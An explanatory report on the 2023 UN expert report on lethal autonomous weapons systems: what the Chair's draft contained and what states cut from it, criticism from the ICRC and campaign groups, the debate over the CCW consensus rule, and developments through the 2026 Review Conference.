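# Reactions to the 2023 UN expert report on autonomous weapons, and the move to the General Assembly

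## What did the 2023 report say, and what was cut from the draft?

In May 2023 a group of government experts meeting at the United Nations in Geneva adopted, by consensus, a short report on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and many governments thought it too weak. Several of them blamed the consensus rule, which lets any one state block a decision. The UN General Assembly in New York, which can decide by vote, passed its own resolution on LAWS before the end of the year.

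An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This is the working description used by the ICRC, which promotes the laws of war and observes the Geneva talks. States have not agreed on a definition, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an introductory page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Simple versions are old, such as land mines, which UNODA counts among the weapons with autonomous functions.

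### The forum and its rules

The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The restrictions are in its protocols, each of which covers a particular kind of weapon. *Keeping Control* (2021), a survey of European policies written for Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, gives the example of Protocol IV, which states adopted in 1995 to prohibit the use and transfer of blinding lasers. Many governments want a similar protocol for autonomous weapons.

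The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on how wars may be fought. Three IHL principles appear throughout the Geneva texts. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out a strike to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Delegations agree that these rules cover autonomous weapons, but not on whether the rules are enough.

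Parties to the CCW took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At a review conference in 2016, they decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every party, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties decide what the group may discuss and for how long, and this decision is called its mandate. For 2023 they gave it ten days, 6–10 March and 15–19 May, under Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil. They also told it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In CCW practice, consensus means that no party objects, so a single delegation can block a report or agree to it only if a sentence is removed.

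The group failed to agree on a substantive report in 2021, and its Belgian chair had to issue the draft as a personal summary. Boulanin attributes much of that failure to Russia and a handful of other states, particularly India and Cuba, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 2022 the group adopted a report, but only after delegations had cut most of the chair's language. They could agree only to recommend that work on the various proposals should "intensify" in 2023.

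### The Chair's draft

At the March 2023 session, states again debated whether to adopt a treaty or voluntary measures, whether a definition had to come first, and whether ethics should count alongside law. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* (SIPRI, 2024) that most states nevertheless supported a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The written proposals ranged from a complete draft Protocol VI, submitted by Argentina, the Philippines and twelve others, to draft articles based on existing IHL, submitted by the United States, the United Kingdom and five allies.

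Damico tried to find the common ground in a draft dated 6 May, the United Nations' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). When the group reconvened on 15 May, Germany and the Philippines read out a joint statement for 52 states, *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023). The signatories called the draft "a very good basis for discussion" and described prohibitions combined with regulations as an approach they all shared. They wanted a substantive report at the end of the week.

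The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea signed, but Russia, China, India and Israel did not. Sri Lanka, which was not among the 52 signatories, also called the draft "a good basis" in a statement from the same day, *Second Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). Accepting the draft as a basis for discussion did not mean agreeing to its text, and within a day the United States and the United Kingdom were arguing against particular clauses.

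### Clause by clause

The draft set out possible measures in eleven paragraphs, 18 to 28. The adopted version, the United Nations' *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), does so in four, 20 to 23.

| Subject | Chair's draft, 6 May | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Para. 19: systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and attack targets with no further human intervention | Para. 20: any characterisation should take account of how the technology may develop |
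| Prohibition | Para. 20: no deployment or use if effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires | Para. 21(b): no use if the weapon cannot comply with IHL |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | Para. 21: development and deployment "must include possible measures, where appropriate" | Para. 22: states "should" set limits when necessary |
| Predictability and explainability | Para. 21(d): among the measures above | Nothing |
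| Control | Para. 23: users must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable the system | Para. 21(c): control is necessary for compliance with the law |
| Accountability | Para. 24: chain of command, attribution of responsibility, training, investigation of incidents | Para. 22(c): training and instructions for operators |
| Risk assessment | Paras. 26–28: unintended attacks, bias, civilian casualties | Nothing |
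| Next mandate | Para. 30: develop "a single set of measures" | Para. 24: left to the parties' 2023 meeting |

Damico had taken his description of the weapons from the most common working definition, hoping to satisfy states such as Türkiye and India that wanted conceptual clarity. According to Boulanin, who cites the UN's recordings, China objected that the wording was not clear enough, and Russia objected that the group had not discussed the matter sufficiently. The sentence that replaced it only advises whoever writes a description later, so every other clause of the report applies to a class of weapons that the report does not define.

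States disagreed over whether to strengthen or weaken the Chair's draft prohibition. His test had some content, since it depended on whether the people using a weapon could foresee and control what it would do, although he tied even this to what IHL already requires. Austria, Ecuador and Cuba wanted to go further by prohibiting weapons that are not predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The United States replied that existing IHL contains no such terms. Russia proposed deleting the sentence. The group settled on wording that Boulanin calls "rather tautological": the weapons "must not be used if they are incapable of being used" in line with IHL. The group also cut the word "deployed", which had appeared beside "used" in the draft.

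The limits on targets, duration and area survived better than the rest of the draft. The two texts differ less here than their verbs suggest. The draft used "must", but it required developers to include only "possible measures, where appropriate", which left much to each state's judgement. The adopted wording, "when necessary, states should", as quoted by Acheson (2023) in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, is weaker still. The adopted list closely follows the Chair's, including the scale of a weapon's operation, but omits his reference to self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. The sentence introducing the list is firm and requires states to meet their obligations under international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, a phrase the Chair had not used.

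The final report left out the draft's entire sub-paragraph on predictability and explainability. The states that objected most strongly included the United States and the United Kingdom, although, as Boulanin points out, both had already adopted similar principles for their own armed forces. The US Defense Department's 2020 list includes traceability and reliability. In Geneva, both states argued that these ideas might be good policy but did not belong in the report because they did not come from IHL. Russia and Israel sought the deletion on the same ground. Austria and Mexico replied that nobody should use existing IHL to block new requirements, since the purpose of the CCW is to continue codifying IHL.

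States settled the clause on control after a similar argument. The draft required those responsible for using a weapon to be "in a position, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that IHL contains no such duty and that the clause would set a higher standard than applies to other weapons. After several revisions, states agreed, in the English that Boulanin quotes, that "Control . . . is needed to uphold compliance with international law", and named distinction, proportionality and precautions. Austria regretted that the word "human" had been dropped before "control". The group had traded the Chair's requirement for a specific ability, qualified by "where feasible", for a general principle that has no such qualifier but does not specify who must exercise control or how.

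The deepest cuts were to the text on accountability and risk. Damico's draft had listed five ways for states to ensure accountability, including a responsible chain of command, design that allows responsibility to be traced to individuals and states, and procedures for reporting and investigating incidents. Three more paragraphs covered the risks of unintended attacks, operators trusting the machine too readily, software bias and harm to civilians. Of all this, only the training of operators remained in the report. Russia argued that these matters are for each state to decide and need no common standard. India criticised the language on attributing responsibility and opposed the procedure for investigating incidents.

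The adopted text still covered legal review of new weapons, but in less detail. The Chair had suggested what reviewers should examine, such as technical performance, intended use and types of target. In the adopted text, states restated their duty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They also encouraged one another to share good practice voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

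The group also affirmed that IHL continues to apply fully to the development and use of autonomous weapons, and that the right of the parties to a conflict to choose their means of warfare is not unlimited. It said that international law and relevant ethical considerations should guide its further work. On ethics, the adopted report goes slightly further than the draft, which mentioned only "ethics reviews" in passing. More than a dozen states, including Germany, Pakistan and the Philippines, had complained that the Chair's prohibition left out both ethics and human control.

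States disagreed about what the GGE should do next. Austria, Cuba, Panama, the Philippines and others wanted to begin negotiating a treaty, while the United States held that the group had not yet exhausted its existing mandate. Damico's "single set of measures" was a compromise, but the United States and a few other states questioned even that. The group recommended only that the CCW parties decide by consensus at their annual meeting. At that meeting, in November, the parties agreed on a new mandate.

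### The last two days

Much of the final bargaining took place in private, and the fullest descriptions of it come from organisations that disliked the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) reports that after the formal meeting closed at 6 p.m. on Thursday 18 May, the Chair invited selected states to a long informal session. Informal talks then filled all of Friday, with no live-stream or recording. The Chair resumed the formal meeting at 5.50 p.m., ten minutes before time ran out, and then went back to informal talks. Russia asked that the campaigners and the ICRC leave the room. Many states opposed this, and there were precedents for letting observers stay, but the Chair ruled that they must go. The meeting went on until 1 a.m.

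The official record supports part of this account and contradicts part of it, since there are recordings from Friday. UN Web TV's *9th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) is a video of nearly three hours from that morning, when a second reading of the draft was on the agenda. The speaker log for the same meeting, filed under the misdated title of the United Nations' *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023), lists 29 delegations speaking between 10:10 and 13:04. Russia spoke ten times, for about 18 minutes in all. The afternoon recording, UN Web TV's *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), began at 15:38, according to the United Nations archive, and lasts two hours and 55 minutes, so it ends at about 18:33. It includes the American doubts about the mandate, close to the end, but nothing from later that night.

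Private talks settled the final wording, but the states that wanted less in the report had already made their case in public. According to Boulanin, states objected to the description of the weapons, to predictability and to the accountability clauses in recorded meetings on Tuesday and Wednesday. In a recorded meeting on Thursday, Austria was already lamenting the loss of the word "human".

Stop Killer Robots also complains that the ICRC and civil society could not comment on the report, and that Russia interrupted the European Union until it could not speak. The United Nations log for Tuesday afternoon only partly supports this. The EU had the floor for nine seconds before the Chair and then Russia spoke. Two hours later, the EU spoke for three minutes, followed by the ICRC and two non-governmental organisations. But on Friday morning, the only identified speakers were states and the Chair.

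Article 36, a British campaign group, also reports in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) that the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and civil society on the Friday "at the insistence of Russia". The adopted report lists the ICRC, the EU and 24 non-governmental organisations as participants but does not mention that anyone had to leave. This omission is weak evidence either way, since such lists cover a whole session and seldom record disputes. The two campaign groups that describe the removal are on the same side of the dispute, so they are not independent witnesses. However, both had people at the talks, and Russia had also raised procedural objections to civil society's participation in 2022.

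According to the official report, the group adopted its text on Friday 19 May, but Article 36 reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday 20 May, which fits the campaign's time of 1 a.m. The discrepancy probably comes from the Chair's draft of 6 May, which already contained the sentence with the 19 May date. Nobody seems to have changed it when the talks ran past midnight.

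## What did the ICRC, campaigners and scholars find wrong with the text?

Critics agreed that the main weakness of the adopted report was a sentence that reads like a ban but forbids only what was already illegal. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement issued after the May session, makes this argument most fully. Campaign groups made some of the same points more sharply and also attacked the paragraph on limits.

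### The ICRC's objections

The ICRC objected that, without the Chair's description, the report leaves open which weapons it covers. The report refers only to weapons based on "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, so a government could accept all its conclusions and still maintain that they do not apply to its own weapon. In the ICRC's view, a weapon that selects its own targets has effects that are hard to foresee and control, which makes the law harder to follow.

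American officials had long replied that the group needed no definition because IHL applies to every weapon. Yet in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States conceded that states disagreed about what the talks should produce because they disagreed about what these weapons are. That disagreement has since narrowed. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft dated 18 December, delegations described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The wording is provisional, since nothing is final until delegations agree on everything.

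Most of the ICRC's criticism concerned the sentence prohibiting states from using autonomous weapons that are incapable of lawful use. The sentence covers only use, so it does not stop a state from developing a weapon that would be unlawful by design. Arguably it also misses weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances, since they can be used lawfully in others. "Perhaps most importantly", the ICRC wrote, the sentence offers no guidance on which types of weapon could never comply. The ICRC concluded that it "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks".

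The report's clauses on development and legal review partly fill these gaps, but a review only establishes whether a weapon would be unlawful. Acheson, who writes for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, complains that a state with an unlawful weapon need not give it up and "is only encouraged to exchange best practices about it". This criticism is fair about development, which no sentence in the report expressly forbids, but overstated about use, since both the prohibition and existing law rule out using a weapon that could never comply. The ICRC's most important complaint still holds, because no paragraph names any type of weapon.

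The ICRC also said the prohibition took too little account of ethics, although the group had agreed that ethical considerations should guide its work. It was especially concerned about weapons that target people. One objection to these weapons is that the law requires attackers to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a sensor may not recognise either condition. Many critics also object on moral grounds that it is degrading to select a person for death by matching sensor data to a profile, even if that person is a lawful target. The United States, by contrast, argues that if a technology helps to protect civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. The two sides disagree about whether the morality of an attack depends only on its results or also on whether a human being chose the target.

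In place of the group's wording, the ICRC proposed two bans. One would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC would include weapons that learn new targets during use, and perhaps all those controlled by machine learning, a way of building software from data instead of hand-written rules. For the remaining autonomous weapons, it wanted states to:

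- restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- allow use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent;
- require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

These restrictions would add a good deal to existing law. A civilian pick-up truck becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to carry ammunition, but it is not military by nature. Under the ICRC's proposal a pilot could still attack the truck, while an autonomous weapon could not.

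### Limits at each state's discretion

Campaigners paid more attention to the paragraph in which states listed possible limits on target types, duration, area and scale. Article 36 considered these limits the only significant content in the report, but dismissed them as "weakly formulated scraps". Acheson called them extremely vague and objected to "when necessary, states should" as one of many caveats "that turn commitments into suggestions". Stop Killer Robots wrote that the paragraph "arguably weakens what is already required by international law", because it lets each state decide whether any limits are required.

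This is hard to sustain as a claim about legal effect. A non-binding report cannot repeal a treaty, and the paragraph opens by stating that countries must meet their obligations under international law. The campaign has a better argument about how governments might cite the text. According to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons must already limit targets, duration and area to comply with IHL, and armed forces generally do so. If that is right, "should" understates the law, and a government that wants looser limits can point to a text that every party accepted.

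Stop Killer Robots also complained that the group had recognised the need for control without explaining what control requires. In its 2024 submission, the United States approvingly quoted the report's sentence on control and added that software and autonomous functions can provide it. Austria had wanted the word "human" in that sentence. Because the adopted wording doesn't specify whether a person must exercise the control, both governments can endorse it while disagreeing on that point.

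### Is the prohibition a tautology?

Stop Killer Robots called the prohibition "a meaningless tautology", and Article 36 called it circular. Boulanin, who is not a campaigner, used nearly the same word.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy pick-up trucks that the enemy uses to carry ammunition. She launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It searches 100 square kilometres of farmland for four hours, comparing what its infrared camera and radar detect with a stored profile of a loaded pick-up. It has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. Farmers drive similar trucks on the same roads. Such a case is plausible. In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to a wider range of targets and environments.

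**Existing law.** Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) set out the most relevant duties in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. The commander must respect distinction and proportionality, do everything feasible to verify that her targets are military, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The law also forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at "a specific military objective". Lawyers disagree about how this applies to a weapon that searches for a type of object. Some think that a class of targets, such as enemy ammunition trucks, is specific enough. Others think the objective must be one particular target, which would make the munition unlawful regardless of the risk to the farmers.

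This launch would probably be illegal even on the more permissive reading. The commander cannot know which trucks will be on the road in the fourth hour, a truck carrying hay would match the profile as well as one carrying ammunition, and nobody can call off a strike that is going wrong. The same munition might well be lawful over a desert that is empty except for enemy vehicles.

The munition clearly fits the description in the Chair's draft. The commander could not use it unless she could anticipate and control its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances, and over this farmland she probably could not. Its developers would have had to build in measures, "where appropriate", to limit its targets, flying time and search area, possibly including a mechanism that destroys or disables it when its time is up. They would also have had to assess how it was likely to perform in the expected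 conditions. Someone would have had to consider whether a radio link was feasible, because if it was, the draft required an ability to interrupt the weapon. If the munition hit a farmer's truck, the state should have had a procedure for investigating. Nearly all these clauses depend on what IHL already requires, so the launch would be judged as it is under existing law, but the draft would have added checks that make an unlawful launch less likely.

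A government could first dispute that the adopted report covers the munition. Even if it does, the prohibition would not apply, because a munition that is lawful over the desert can be used lawfully. The commander would need "control", but her government could claim that the stored profile and four-hour timer provide it. She would still have to comply with IHL and, when necessary, should limit the targets, duration and area. These limits are sensible, since the attack might become lawful if she cut the search to ten minutes over a stretch of road that scouts had just found clear of civilians. But the report contains no test for how tight the limits have to be.

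The charge of tautology is therefore fair as a criticism of the prohibition, which has no effect in this example. It is less fair of the report as a whole, because the report at least identifies flying time and search area as things a state may need to restrict, and neither is in the general rules of IHL.

### What would a more specific ban have covered?

States could have answered the ICRC's main complaint only by naming weapons that can never comply with IHL. Experts can agree on some of these weapons. In January 2024 SIPRI brought 22 experts, most of them IHL lawyers, to Stockholm to discuss hypothetical weapons much like the one above. Bruun (2024) reports the results in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

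The experts first considered a loitering munition that searched for enemy tanks for two hours over 20 square kilometres, with no radio link and no civilians present. Most tolerated it, largely because a tank remains a lawful target throughout the flight, but many thought its 85 per cent accuracy was too low in any setting. When the organisers changed the targets to pick-up trucks in military use and the setting to one where civilians might be present, everyone wanted much stricter controls. More than half argued that nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon against such targets.

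The experts disagreed about machine learning too. In one variation, it raised the accuracy of the tank-hunting munition to 95 per cent but made its behaviour harder to predict. About half of the experts rejected this version because they thought users could no longer understand the system well enough to anticipate what it would do. The other half thought tight limits on time and area could compensate. The experts also split evenly over a munition that would attack soldiers in trenches.

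Nearly all of them ruled out weapons that keep learning after activation and weapons that target civilians taking part in the fighting. They also agreed that an accuracy of 50 per cent or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate in all circumstances. This was a small group speaking off the record, and some of its objections were ethical, so its conclusions are not a statement of the law. But this level of agreement suggests that the GGE could have named at least some examples in 2023 if all its members had been willing.

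The exercise also partly supports the adopted text. Experts who opposed outright bans relied on strict limits on targets, duration and area, the same kinds of limits that states had listed in the report. Bruun cites the report as evidence that states agree on these kinds of limits, but she judges that their shared assumptions "mostly restate existing IHL obligations".

### The case for the report

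Some governments saw no problem with restating the law. The United States holds that IHL already provides the prohibitions and regulations that autonomous weapons need, and that the 2023 report reflects this. It fears that new restrictions would hold back precise weapons and leave armies with older ones that endanger civilians more. Acheson calls this kind of reasoning circular, because the same governments say that existing law is sufficient and that it contains no inherent ban on autonomous weapons. But the two claims are compatible, since general rules can govern how an army uses a weapon without banning it.

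A better objection comes from the American submission itself, in which the United States stresses the importance of going beyond "simply reaffirming the applicability of IHL". It points to the draft articles that it had proposed with six other states. These would forbid the design of autonomous weapons:

- to target civilians or spread terror among them;
- to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm;
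- to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible.

The articles introduce this list as a way to prevent weapons that are by nature "incapable of use in accordance with IHL". The GGE adopted almost the same phrase without the list. Most of the listed items also restate existing law, but they apply to design and give some idea of what an illegal autonomous weapon would be like. On this point the report offers less than a leading opponent of treaty negotiations had proposed.

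The ICRC viewed the report more favourably than the campaigners did. It wrote that the structure of prohibitions and limitations "could form the basis for new international rules", and called the limits on target, duration, area and scale important, provided that states make them more specific. It also welcomed the report's recognition that IHL applies fully to the development and use of these weapons. Boulanin also judged that the conclusions, though "much slimmer than originally intended", reflected the spirit of the two-tier approach.

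These modest points carry some weight because the group adopted them by consensus. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States all took part in the session, and none of them blocked a text under which control is necessary and limits on targets, time and place are sometimes needed, so negotiators can hold them to those points. The group also recalled its 2019 guiding principles, which deal with human responsibility and accountability, so it still had some common position on those subjects after the Chair's clauses on them were deleted.

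### The ICRC's position since 2023

The ICRC still supports the two bans it proposed and has set out in more detail what it thinks existing law requires. In its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, it observes that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present and almost always under a human operator's supervision. It warns that loitering munitions and other offensive systems are eroding these practices.

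In March 2026 the ICRC reissued the paper with an executive summary. According to the summary, commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for foreseeable changes after launch. The commander in the invented example would have to judge in advance every vehicle that might match the profile within 100 square kilometres over four hours. The ICRC considers such an assessment possible only under strict constraints.

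The ICRC derives all this from existing law but still wants a treaty, because it believes that without clear limits, future practice may weaken the protections that IHL now gives. Its list of restrictions includes self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary, which the Chair had proposed in 2023 and the group had cut.

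## Was the consensus rule to blame, and what did states say?

Most of the organisations that disliked the 2023 report also blamed the forum. Acheson's analysis urged governments to leave the CCW, and Stop Killer Robots said the convention could make no further progress. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, had already made the fullest version of their argument in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which it wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic six months before the May session.

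### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch criticised the CCW because its parties had no common purpose, decided everything by consensus and set no deadlines, and because some of them tried to shut out campaigners and international organisations.

Most of the evidence came from the preceding year. At the review conference of December 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, said a binding instrument was urgently needed. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol, and the conference told the GGE only to consider proposals and work out "possible measures". In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the GGE's agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions.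 In July most states wanted 20 days of talks for 2023. Russia and a few others objected, and the parties later settled on ten.

As examples of an alternative, Human Rights Watch pointed to three treaties that states had negotiated after losing patience with a consensus forum. Groups of willing governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the UN. The General Assembly started the talks that led to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In all three cases, the negotiators shared a goal, could decide by vote and worked to a deadline.

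After the General Assembly passed its resolution, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) named the consensus rule as the "main reason" for the lack of progress in Geneva. The 2022 analysis had begun with a different problem, the lack of a common purpose. Changing the voting rule would not make Russia or the United States want a treaty. The negotiators of the three model treaties shared a purpose largely because the states that disagreed stayed away. For example, no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

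Article 36 suspected that the opponents were deliberately using the forum to keep other states from starting a process elsewhere. It asked why Russia, China, India and the United States had let the 2023 report contain anything, since a failure to agree would have made such a process more likely. In its view, Russia and the United States conceded just enough to keep the other states "on the hook". It also blamed European governments, which it expected to excuse their own inaction by presenting the limits on targets and duration as progress.

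This would explain why Russia, after trying to delete much of the Chair's draft, did not block the report. But ordinary bargaining would have produced the same result, since states that want a report to say little often accept somewhat more in exchange for agreement. The United States revealed at least part of its motive when it said publicly that it did not want a parallel process.

### What governments wanted

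Governments disagreed about two things, whether to make new law and where to make it.

Some states wanted a treaty by whatever route. At the 2021 review conference, Austria called for urgent negotiations on prohibitions. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Austria took the issue to the General Assembly that October.

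Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other states had already written and sponsored a draft CCW protocol, Protocol VI. A state could support both a CCW protocol and the move to the General Assembly. In 2026, Austria was among seven countries that asked the CCW to negotiate a protocol within a year.

**Some states wanted to work in the CCW first and settle the legal form later.** Article 36 listed Germany, France and the United Kingdom among the states that defended the CCW as the right forum. In October 2026 Germany and France joined some 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, but the United Kingdom did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

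**Some states did not want new law.** Russia opposed any new rules, even voluntary ones. The United States favoured voluntary measures based on existing international humanitarian law. In July 2022, Russia, the United States and India argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines do not panic. Cuba replied that a human tendency to panic might be a good thing. Japan, a US ally, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions.

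Dissatisfied governments were more careful than campaigners about blaming the consensus rule. The clearest complaint came at the end of the 2021 review conference, when Switzerland and 15 other states said that nobody should abuse the forum's consensus practice and asked those who invoked it to do so "responsibly and seldom". They criticised how some states used the rule but did not ask to replace it.

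In May 2023, 52 states asked for a substantive report but did not get one. Some of them then turned to the General Assembly in New York, but no CCW party blocked the talks in Geneva from continuing.

### The defence of the CCW

On 1 November 2023, Russia and the United States defended the Geneva talks while explaining their votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Russia argued that the GGE adopts substantive reports and balances humanitarian concerns with national defence interests. The United States said the CCW has the necessary expertise, and it opposed creating a parallel process.

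Russia's first point was weak at the time. The latest report was thin partly because Russia had asked the group to delete much of the draft. The claim about balance is harder to dismiss, because the CCW brings together the governments that build these weapons and those that want to restrict them. But under the consensus rule, any state that puts defence first can stop a new restriction, while states that want restrictions can only block a text, which leaves existing law in place.

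The American argument about expertise is stronger. The clause-by-clause dispute of May 2023 depended on what IHL already requires and what a commander can do after launch, and delegations in Geneva had spent nearly ten years on such questions. Human Rights Watch replied that the General Assembly is open to every UN member and can address issues the Geneva talks had neglected, such as human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race. The CCW has 128 parties, compared with the UN's 193 members.

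Defenders of the CCW also argue that a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the states that make the weapons. For example, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, ends by arguing that if Japan joined a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States, it would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

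Campaigners answer that past treaties changed behaviour even in countries that had not joined, by making the weapons disreputable. Textron, then the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had never joined the convention that bans them. Even so, the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. Autonomy may also be harder to stigmatise than a type of bomb, since it often depends on software that outsiders cannot see.

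The argument about membership applies to the CCW too. A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, and 111 of the 128 parties had joined the one on blinding lasers by May 2026. Russia or the United States could let the others adopt a protocol and then stay outside it. They are more likely to join a CCW protocol than a treaty negotiated elsewhere, because they would have helped to write it, but the consensus rule also lets them block it.

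### Three more years under the same rule

On 17 November 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE a new mandate to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. They did not say whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so the wording committed nobody to new law. The mandate still went further than anything the group had managed to recommend in May. The group was to meet for ten days a year and finish preferably by the end of 2025, according to the official record (United Nations, 2025).

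The parties agreed on this mandate sixteen days after the First Committee voted by a large majority to take up the subject. The timing fits Article 36's theory that opponents concede more in Geneva when other states can take the issue to another forum. But this is only one case, and the previous mandate was ending anyway.

A Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then led the group through successive versions of a "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 states also submitted their statement to the parties' annual meeting that November. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which left little time to discuss the statement. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the text as a basis for negotiations,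 according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞 summarises the elements, and several of them resemble clauses that states had removed from Damico's draft in 2023:

- a description of the weapons, as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator;
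- an ability to stop or deactivate the weapon, where feasible;
- measures against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting the machine too readily;
- a statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

The description excludes cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment of attack. It would therefore cover the truck-hunting munition in the earlier example, because the commander chose neither. The 2023 report left it open to dispute whether that munition was covered.

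Critics were still disappointed. The ICRC pointed out that the group had again failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating. The organisation had been harsher in 2022, when it called the forum incapable of meaningful progress.

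### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements, and had very different proposals before them. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, had circulated a compromise in October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
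|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose nature is left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In its working paper, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven countries replied, in effect, that the remaining disagreements should be handled in the negotiations and that another round of discussion would not settle them.

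Most of the conference agreed with the seven that a treaty was needed, though not on their timetable. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the week. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), from the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo, also puts the number at nearly 100 and names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate.

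Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold reports that by Thursday evening states had bracketed every operative part of the proposed protocol mandate, meaning none of it was agreed. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight it changed back to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, and then to one without that presumption.

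By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold also relays talk in the corridors that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

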